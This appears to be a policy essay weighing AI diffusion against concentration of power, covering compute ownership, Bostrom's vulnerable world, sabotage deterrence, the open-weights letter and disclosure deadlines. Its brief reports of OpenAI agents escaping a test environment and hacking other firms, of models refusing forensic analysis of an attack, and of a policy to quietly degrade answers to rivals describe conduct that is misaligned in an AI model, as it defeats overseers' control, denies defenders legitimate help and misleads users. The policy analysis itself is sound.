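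*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, maps nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards that offer an alternative to the dominant companies. Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study such projects, and they conclude that concentration need not be the endpoint. They find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that everywhere else there are working systems, which do not depend on matching the frontier. These systems help a broadcaster or clinic that wants its own modest model, but they do not help much against an organisation that uses frontier models to gain power.

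The spread of AI models does not seem to have made ownership of computing power less concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner, but their share rose while open-weight models improved and spread widely. Open models may even have helped these companies a little, since someone has to host them.

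Adding up Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) takes 16 million as its reference figure for chips in operation, so their share was around 38%. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. A company with the best model may therefore still need the consent of rivals that own its hardware, which is some protection against a takeover by a developer alone.

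That protection could weaken. The same Epoch AI article describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own computing power every year, as OpenAI recently did, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. The scenario is only an illustration, and according to the article, such growth is unlikely to continue without a transformation of the economy.

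### Four combinations

Since a capability can spread without power spreading, there are four possible worlds to consider.

| | Power is concentrated | Power is dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Few have dangerous capabilities** | One leader keeps its systems private and rivals are far behind. Outsiders can do little harm, but the leader might take over. | Several independent actors have similar systems, check one another and let nothing dangerous out. Both risks are fairly low. |
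| **Many have dangerous capabilities** | Anyone can get older dangerous capabilities, while a few actors hold the newest systems and most of the chips. Both risks are high. | Many actors are near the frontier and keep few secrets. Misuse is a serious risk, but nobody can dominate. |

The trade-off argument considers only two cases. In one, power is concentrated and the leader has exclusive access to advanced AI, which could help it stage a coup. In the other, both AI capabilities and power are widely spread. Giving everyone access to the capabilities would move the world towards the second case only if the recipients also had the chips and institutions to use them.

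Nuclear weapons come close to avoiding both concentration and proliferation. Several states have them, none of those states can override all the others, and no private person has a bomb. That situation would be harder to maintain with AI, because the holders would have to agree to keep their systems closed, and even then falling costs would eventually let outsiders build equivalent ones.

The bottom-left combination resembles the present in some ways. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, while a few American companies hold stronger systems and five companies own most of the chips. But these companies compete with one another and with Chinese developers a few months behind, so nobody yet has power that others cannot check. The situation would get much worse if the leading companies automated AI research and widened their lead while criminals still had GLM-5.3.

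The dangers could also reinforce each other in that world, which simply adding up the risks does not account for. Under waves of attacks with old tools, hospitals and governments would need the leader's newer tools to defend themselves. The attacks might also persuade voters to accept emergency powers.

A better calculation would also separate the closest rival's lag from the lone attacker's. With efficiency tripling each year, a rival that spends half as much as the leader is about seven and a half months behind, and a lone attacker with $100,000 is more than eight years behind. Doubling the rival's budget would remove its lag without helping the attacker, while publishing the leader's weights would remove both lags.

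### Who receives the capability

Withholding a model affects people differently because some have other ways to get an equivalent. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency, with ordinary defenders and with opportunists. A state agency can steal weights, copy a model by distillation or use a foreign one. A small organisation defending its own network often can't. If a group finds substitutes at a rate *λ* per year, and the model is worth *q* to it, then releasing the weights now adds on average

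*q* × e^(−*λt*)

to what the group would otherwise have after *t* years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 61% of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, so release adds only 0.39*q* for them. It adds 0.50*q* for defenders and nearly the full *q* for opportunists, who had almost no other route.

With these numbers, release closes the gap between adversaries and defenders but increases the number of people able to attack. Commey concludes that a narrower gap can come with higher total risk. The result also depends on which group has better substitutes. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release helps adversaries almost four times as much as it helps defenders. Nobody has measured these rates, and the formula treats each group's search as independent, although one leak could supply everyone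 at once.

Spreading a capability to a rival state does the most to stop one country from dominating the others. Such a state is also hard to delay, because it has the resources to train its own models or steal someone else's. But it may misuse AI on a larger scale than any criminal, and any safety agreement would have to include it. Its strength also doesn't protect people inside the leading country from their own head of state.

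Spreading a capability to other firms gives customers alternatives and makes it harder for one company to bias or withdraw the systems everybody uses. Established firms have a lot to lose from launching an attack, though the capability may be easier to steal from them than from the original developer. If all the new competitors are in the same country, however, their government can still restrict them together. Access for foreign firms is therefore more important, but it also makes it harder for the government to keep a dangerous capability from hostile states.

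Lone individuals probably add most to the risk of misuse and least to the balance of power, because a person with one graphics chip can't compete with a company that has a million. Individuals still gain the ability to repair their own software, and a model that runs on their own computer gives them a source of advice that the largest companies can't easily alter. That could help if a few companies shape what voters hear, provided people use the model and its maker has no agenda of its own.

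Sharing dangerous capabilities with auditors and legislators, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would give few potential attackers access, since a few hundred supervised users are much easier to monitor than the public. Sharing them with security agencies is riskier, because those agencies might help a head of state seize power. Whoever picks the recipients also gains power, as the US Commerce Department did over Mythos 5 in June.

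## Who argues for slow diffusion, who for fast, and how do they answer each other?

When a capability does not go to everyone, somebody has to decide who gets it. Advocates of slow diffusion mainly fear what those left out would do with the capability, while advocates of fast diffusion mainly fear whoever makes the decision. Few hold either view without qualification. Bostrom, who has written about the danger of spreading destructive knowledge, has little faith in secrecy, and some of the companies that signed the most prominent defence of open models in 2026 keep their own strongest models closed.

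### Bostrom's urn

Two years after his paper on openness, Bostrom considered what would happen if one invention made mass destruction easy. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

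His example is a nuclear bomb that needs only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If such a simple bomb had been possible when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could have begged other physicists not to publish, but persuading them would have meant telling them why. If a government had closed every physics department, the dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities.

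Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as 15% of humanity dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom does not try to prove the hypothesis, but he thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

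Bostrom gives limited support to those who simply want a longer diffusion lag. He regards secrecy as a stopgap, because others will rediscover the idea. Restricting materials works for a scarce ingredient such as uranium, but not for one found in every house. Punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction. He does suggest some narrow restrictions, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. An AI developer imposes much the same restriction when it offers its model as a hosted service and keeps the weights.

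A general cure would need policing that stops almost every would-be destroyer in advance and a world authority able to make states comply, and neither exists. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual". In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, so police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs watch the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Every country would have to take part, including any that objected in order to protect its citizens' privacy. Under his hypothesis, the world authority could be one dominant superpower that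 imposed the system on the rest.

As Bostrom concedes, this solution would create the power that advocates of fast diffusion fear. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could use it to find everyone who disagreed, and a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone demonstrate a better way. Even a system that stayed switched off would be a kind of "turnkey totalitarianism".

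Bostrom replies that waiting is dangerous too, because such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. A well-meaning government that starts in calm times may also build something less oppressive than a frightened one that starts after losing a city. Designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system runs. That safeguard would fail in the scenarios of Davidson and colleagues, where AI systems loyal to one person replace officials, because the parties would no longer be independent. Constant surveillance might also turn more people against society and so enlarge the residual. Bostrom doesn't say whether the system is worth having, only that the reason to build it is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

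### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for a narrower kind of slow diffusion in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists by controlling chips and model weights, controls that Toner likens to nuclear nonproliferation. But they accept that several great powers will have advanced AI, and they rely on threats to stop any one of them from getting far ahead of the others.

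*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains why states might threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrent. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too. Either prospect gives them a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Attacks could escalate from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks and then to bombing data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Such projects are currently easy to attack because their data centres are too large and hot to bury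 easily, their security is lax and their chips come through fragile supply chains.

If MAIM works, it prevents one state from dominating the others by holding back the leader rather than speeding up the followers. It does little for people inside each great power, whose government would have dangerous capabilities that they lack.

MIRI, which shares the aim of stopping superintelligence, doubts that the threat of attack would work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI checks the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence, starting with whether rivals can detect the step that would trigger an attack. Progress towards automated research is gradual, so a state may never take a single step that clearly justifies one. Developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less than developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of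 attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if a state can already detect breaches.

Sabotage may also delay a project rather than stop it. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

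A rough calculation shows why delay may not deter. Suppose that a project costs 1 unit, that success would be worth *G* units, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. A government that looks only at its average gain will go ahead if

(1 − *s*) × *G* > 1

If superintelligence is worth 100 times the cost of the project, sabotage must succeed more than 99% of the time to make building it a bad bet. If sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, the government still gets back an average of 10 units for each one it spends. To deter it, saboteurs would have to add a punishment of more than 10 units each time they succeed. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that because both sides believe everything is at stake, the threat would have to extend to attacks on things unrelated to AI, which could start a wider war. Cautious leaders might give in to a weaker threat, since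 few governments want a 90% chance of losing a huge investment.

Other critics raise similar objections. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford lists unclear red lines, poor visibility and the difficulty of identifying an attacker as differences from nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to monitor a rival's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage over time, deterrence will depend solely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

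Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States will want to attack a threatening project whether or not the practice has a name, so they would do better to discuss in advance which steps would provoke which response. Vague lines can still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the power grid. The attacker's identity hardly matters, because sabotage delays the project either way. Critics fear that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months or years. They also see MAIM as a way to hold off disaster for some years, until states can agree on proper verification.

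*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that its plan doesn't create the tension, but that doesn't mean the plan reduces it. The plan's two halves also conflict. Keeping weights from terrorists requires strong security at every developer, while deterrence requires great powers to be able to spy on and damage each other's projects. A developer could in principle secure its weights and leave its cooling plant exposed, but its guards would have trouble telling a rival's spies from ordinary thieves. MIRI's proposal would avoid some of this conflict by setting limits much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily, but everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

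### Accepting a monopoly

Someone convinced that future weapons will favour attackers can go further and accept the concentration of power. Suppose the United States and China nationalise their leading AI developers and together stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. They would have to do this before training became too cheap to police. A few officials would then control all serious military force. But AI would have made their countries so rich that looking after everybody would cost almost nothing, so ordinary people could live very well even if only some of those officials slightly preferred it.

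This argument depends on whether defence is hopeless. A defender has to protect everything, but an attacker can choose the weakest point or release two pandemics at once. Missile defence has a similar problem, since an enemy can respond to expensive interceptors by building a few more missiles or putting the bomb in a shipping container. Preparations that work against an ordinary virus may fail against an organism unlike any that doctors have treated. If even one such weapon becomes cheap, adding more defenders with good AI won't help much.

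A slight preference offers the public little protection, however. Hadshar's point about lost leverage applies here, because people could neither strike nor rebel if the officials or their successors changed their minds. Most people would also not consider it a good outcome for a population to be comfortable but have no say in its government. And the two governments would have to keep trusting each other when either could gain enormously by cheating. The best reply is that even a bad government leaves people alive. That will persuade someone who thinks the alternative is probably extinction, but hardly anyone who puts the chance of extinction at a few per cent and expects to be able to lower it.

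### Howard and the people with full access

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the programmer Jeremy Howard (2023) made an early case that restriction is the greater danger. He was responding to a draft of the European Union's AI Act and to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper written partly by people with ties to OpenAI and Google. Both proposed safety standards for developing the most capable models, and the white paper also proposed licences.

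He reasons that because an advanced model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, no developer can guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a narrow, filtered service. But the company's staff can still retrain the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one. This would give them far more power than anyone who sees only the filtered service, including the governments that regulate them. Everyone else who wants power would try to steal the model, bribe somebody for it or spend about $100 million training their own, so the technology would end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous. A licensing board that decides who may build such models might itself become the most powerful group in the world.

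Howard would regulate what people do with AI. He would require anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure to disclose this, and would have governments secure chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. Otherwise he wants open models, because he thinks most people will use them to create and to protect. He sees the claim that ordinary people cannot be trusted with power as the same argument once made against mass education and the vote.

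Howard's forecast that restriction would fail has held up fairly well, since open models now trail closed ones by months. He also imagined gamers around the world lending their graphics chips to train large models together, which would have made limits on computing power unenforceable. So far, the most advanced models are still trained in enormous data centres. His claim that developing a model cannot by itself cause harm looks weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked other companies. Howard could answer that running a model in a test counts as using it, but then a regulator of uses would have to inspect laboratories, which is close to what he opposed.

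The main objection is that most people's good intentions do not help when one attacker is enough, as in the earlier example of 999 harmless institutions and one determined man. Howard replies that if AI can find a weak point for an attacker, it can find it for the authorities too, and that protecting every benchtop DNA printer, for example, is a much smaller job than policing every computer. This reply works well for biology, where an attacker needs equipment, but poorly for hacking, where every computer with a flaw would need protecting.

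### The letter and its signatories

Three years later, companies with money at stake took up the cause. On 17 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights within days. A week later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, published his first post on X, opposing a possible American ban. He shared a letter that Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) attributed to a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open weights. The worry was reasonable, since the US government had forced Fable 5 offline six weeks earlier.

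The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published by Microsoft (2026), first argues that open weights spare hospitals and start-ups the cost of training a strong model, and that competition spreads the gains from AI beyond a few companies. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights, but argue that defenders need comparable models because attackers already use advanced AI. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see, and that if the world relies on a few of them, a single failure could do widespread harm. The letter asks for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, shared data and testing tools, and no premature restrictions. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that unlawful copying of closed models deserves targeted remedies.

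More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, and many would profit from what they asked for. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Fireworks AI and Together AI host open models. DoorDash, Spotify and Uber buy AI for their products and gain from cheaper suppliers. The signatories also include Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research collective EleutherAI, which have supported open technology for reasons other than profit.

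OpenAI is the surprising signatory. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI then signed the letter, and in August its president warned publicly about open models with near-frontier hacking skills. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questioned whether support like OpenAI's was genuine. These positions can be reconciled because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to release anything. OpenAI and Google, which both signed, publish some open-weight models but reserve their best for paying customers. OpenAI's support for *Pacing the Frontier*, in the same month, is also consistent with the letter, since a company can want both slower progress at the frontier and wide access to less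 advanced models. But if every signatory behaved this way, old capabilities would spread while the newest stayed with a few companies, so the risks from proliferation and from power concentration would both be high.

Anthropic, which has its own stake in closed models, did not sign. Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" because nobody can monitor a model after its weights are public, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*.

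Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to release their models' weights. Three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a company short of chips, partly because of American export controls, can release its weights and let other firms' data centres serve the model. Export controls meant to hold Chinese developers back have therefore made openness more attractive to them, which may have sped up the spread of their models.

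A good example supports the letter's point about defenders, even though the letter comes from interested parties. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators turned first to two of Anthropic's models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that these refused a large part of the work because their safeguards classified the analysis of an attack as an attack. The investigators used an open model instead. A critic can answer that defenders need access and the public does not, so Anthropic could give investigators a version with fewer safeguards, as it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. That would have helped Hugging Face, which is well known, but a small clinic would have to prove its good faith to a foreign company in the middle of a break-in.

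The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. A volunteer who finds a flaw in Linux can send a fix to everyone, but a safety researcher who finds that a model will help design malware cannot fix the copies criminals have saved. Several research groups are trying to build models that resist tampering, or to train models without dangerous data. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every tampering attack.

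### A commons for researchers

The same summary quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. This is a better argument than the claim that openness makes everyone safer, because it holds even if attackers gain from open weights. The difficulty is that open weights disperse the provision of AI services much more than they disperse frontier development or chip ownership.

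One response is to disperse development itself. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, rejects "openness at all costs" and accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work at the frontier. Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a rival system, then reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski was more troubled that the company had thought the decision was its to make.

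Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would share frontier-scale computing power and give leading scientists independent access to the best models. He cites the internet as a precedent, which telecommunications companies might have closed off if engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee had not kept its protocols open. He also argues that more researchers would find more mistakes. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which signed the letter and which Chan expects to host Kimi K3, so he too has something to gain from strong models that no rival controls.

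The internet is an imperfect precedent because anyone with an ordinary computer could adopt its protocols, whereas a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train. Konwinski admits that even a rich commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, though he hopes scarcity would lead it to methods the companies overlook. The commons would also have to decide whether to release everything, which would add to the misuse he worries about, or hold dangerous models back, which would make its managers gatekeepers themselves. He does not discuss this choice, but a public body that has to explain its refusals would at least be easier to challenge than a company.

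### The case against drastic measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against the restrictions more than they argue for openness. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that governments may need extraordinary powers to stop some products because AI's dangers can surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The American order against Anthropic in June came close on all three counts, although it relied on existing legal powers.

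Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to escalate. Restricting chips or new releases might gain a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and then perhaps license each release or limit where researchers may work. Other dual-use technologies will follow AI, each with its own case for new powers, whereas governments had to build nuclear controls only once. They therefore ask supporters of restrictions to state in advance where the restrictions should stop.

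They cite precedents for both sides. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But after terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

Their alternative is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing in hospitals, schools and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help regardless of who attacks or what tool they use. Bostrom and Howard also want to guard the laboratory stage, so people who disagree about almost everything else could support that part now.

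Kapoor and Narayanan cite automatic bug-finding programs such as fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, as evidence that defence can keep up. Fuzzers have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. But AI may be more dangerous than this comparison suggests. A skilled person still has to turn the fault a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas OpenAI's latest models can break into a hardened simulated network from start to finish. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were not painless. In the early days of the web, fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

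A more serious difficulty is that governments are bad at building resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American record is underwhelming. Restriction is tempting because a president can order it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that it is also brittle, since one breakthrough that makes training much cheaper would defeat it and leave society unprepared for the damage. This is a strong argument for starting on resilience now but a weaker one against short restrictions while that work goes on, and they accept that early testing before release could give defenders useful time. Toner's adaptation buffer and the proposals of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin start from a similar premise.

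### Two ways to lose a free society

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier warn of both dangers without ranking them in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, their 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can). They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and restrain each other. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A state that uses AI for surveillance and control might become despotic. If private actors gain powerful AI quickly and the state does not, the government may lose its legitimacy and its ability to govern. Harris's narrow path is a similar idea for a general audience.

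The framework also considers how fast the state itself adopts AI, and under what supervision, which the lag leaves out. A tax office or court that still works on paper may be unable to cope when citizens and companies use AI agents to file thousands of claims a day. Conversely, a police force may adopt AI faster than judges can oversee it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier therefore recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that can adapt.

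One objection is that almost anyone can agree to avoid both extremes, but the corridor framework doesn't specify where they begin. Bostrom's hypothesis raises a harder objection. If a black ball were invented, a free society might be unable to survive without surveillance that would end its freedom, and there would be no corridor left. A defender could reply that the corridor's width depends partly on institutions, because a state with competent agencies and independent courts can tolerate faster diffusion than one without them. That seems right for fraud and hacking, but such institutions would offer little protection against a weapon as easy to make as Szilard's imaginary bomb.

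*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects an either/or choice, in this case about releasing individual models. It proposes several tiers of release, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Its survey of developers and governments found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, so each developer currently follows its own rules.

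The authors' views on offence and defence explain much of the disagreement about who should have the capability.

| Position | Risk ranked first | Who would have the capability | Assumption about offence and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, if the hypothesis is true | Mass destruction, by individuals or by states | Those whom a strong authority permits, under close watch | At some level of technology, attack becomes too easy for ordinary defences |
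| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | One state dominating or losing control of AI, and terrorism | Several great powers, but not terrorists | Terrorists' weapons are hard to stop, but states can still sabotage one another's AI projects |
| Permanent monopoly | Cheap weapons of mass destruction | The American and Chinese governments | Attack stays ahead of defence indefinitely |
| Howard | A few companies or officials controlling AI | Everyone | Many well-meaning users with full access can outmatch the few attackers |
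| Microsoft and the other signatories | Dependence on a few closed providers | Anyone who downloads the weights | Defenders hold their own if their models are as good as the attackers' |
| Konwinski | A few companies deciding who works at the frontier | Researchers at many institutions | Misuse could be catastrophic, and wider research is the best way to find and correct dangers |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Escalating government control that fails in the end | The public, perhaps after a short delay for testing | Attackers may lead for a while, but investment in resilience can restore the balance |
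| Bullock, Hammond and Krier | Loss of liberty to a despotic state or to a collapse of government | State and society together, under mutual checks | The outcome depends on whether public institutions keep pace with private users |

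## Can a temporary delay protect the public without entrenching the leader?

People who disagree about who should have a dangerous capability can often agree on a short delay, as even Kapoor and Narayanan do, provided that defenders use the time to prepare. The delay has to last long enough for software makers, hospitals and power companies to do so. It also has to end, because whoever holds the capability in the meantime has an advantage over everyone else.

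### Lengthening the buffer

Toner agrees that AI will make very harmful attacks easier, that enough people will attempt them, and that society can't yet stop them reliably. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep the capability from spreading, because falling costs would make the controls increasingly invasive and less effective.

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and ends when the capability is widely available. Earlier warning would lengthen it, and so would limited restrictions that delay wide availability. Toner values the current practice of keeping new models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want something similar, such as holding back open releases for a year or two.

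The other way is to get the warning sooner. Some developers now run trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. Better forecasting should appeal to anyone who worries about concentrated power, because it gives people more time without giving any company exclusive use of a model. If a city learns in January instead of June that AI will soon be able to break into its water system, it gains five months to prepare. The warning has to be convincing, though, since few councils will spend money on a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

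In cybersecurity, Toner would use the delay to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. In biology, she suggests screening orders for sensitive materials, stockpiling protective equipment, improving outbreak detection, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She is an expert in neither field and offers these ideas as sketches. Much of this work doesn't need a frontier model, so people left out of a developer's early-access programme could start on it anyway.

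She acknowledges that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that infrastructure companies might take too long to change. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and geopolitical turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse. She has much less faith in adaptation if AI systems escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

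Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had made a broader case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, as distinct from changing how far the capability spreads. Their measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against ransomware, for example, police might arrest a gang before it attacks, a hospital might install a patch that keeps the gang out, and a good backup might let the hospital recover. Unlike Toner, they also apply the approach to the risk of losing control to AI decision-makers.

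Vitalik Buterin worries about concentrated power as much as about attacks. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, especially those that protect people without putting anybody in charge. In a 2025 follow-up he added a fallback for if the world needed more time, in which governments could cut the available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Chips in large data centres would need fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could stop one company and let another continue. The plan would need new chips and the consent of the major powers, and neither exists. But it avoids the main difficulty with giving selected defenders a head start, because nobody would have to choose who gets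 one.

### Why software companies get 90 days

The software industry has long used temporary secrecy. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company that makes the software, then publishes the details about 90 days later, whether or not the company has fixed it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2008 paper by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, concludes that the best deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, because the company needs time to write a fix but also a reason to hurry.

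An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that fixing a flaw within *t* days costs the vendor $8.1 million divided by *t*, so a faster fix costs more. While the flaw is secret, it causes users $1,000 of harm a day, because an attacker may find it independently. After publication, it causes $20,000 of harm a day until the vendor ships a fix. The vendor bears only a ninth of this harm, through lost customers.

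| Policy | Day the vendor ships the fix | Cost of the fix | Harm to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 60 | $134,000 | $1,207,000 | $1,342,000 |
| Publish after 90 days | 90 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Never publish | 270 | $30,000 | $270,000 | $300,000 |

The vendor is slow to ship a fix when it has no deadline, because its customers bear most of the harm. A 90-day deadline leads it to ship on day 90, since waiting another day would save it only $1,000 and cost it about $2,200.

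The deadline works only while secrecy protects users. Suppose that AI lets attackers find secret flaws as easily as published ones. The harm is then $20,000 a day whether or not the flaw is published, so the vendor ships on day 60 regardless and the deadline achieves nothing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is pushing the industry in this direction. AI agents can find the same flaw independently and cheaply, and attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit in hours rather than days or weeks. Defenders would then need better tools than attackers have, so Landolt and colleagues ask how long a developer should reserve a new model for defenders.

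### A game about early access

The game has three players, a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer chooses a number of weeks, *W*, during which only the defender has its new model and the attacker has the previous one. The defender and attacker then race to fix or exploit the same software flaws, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then strike every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. The attacker can also wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it.

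Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the model. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated them from test results. With Mythos Preview, for example, the attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding the flaw and then a 26% chance each week of building the exploit. On average he needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

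The same sum for other models, with an extra week for the defender to ship the patch, gives the times below.

| Model | Attacker's weeks to a working exploit | Defender's weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
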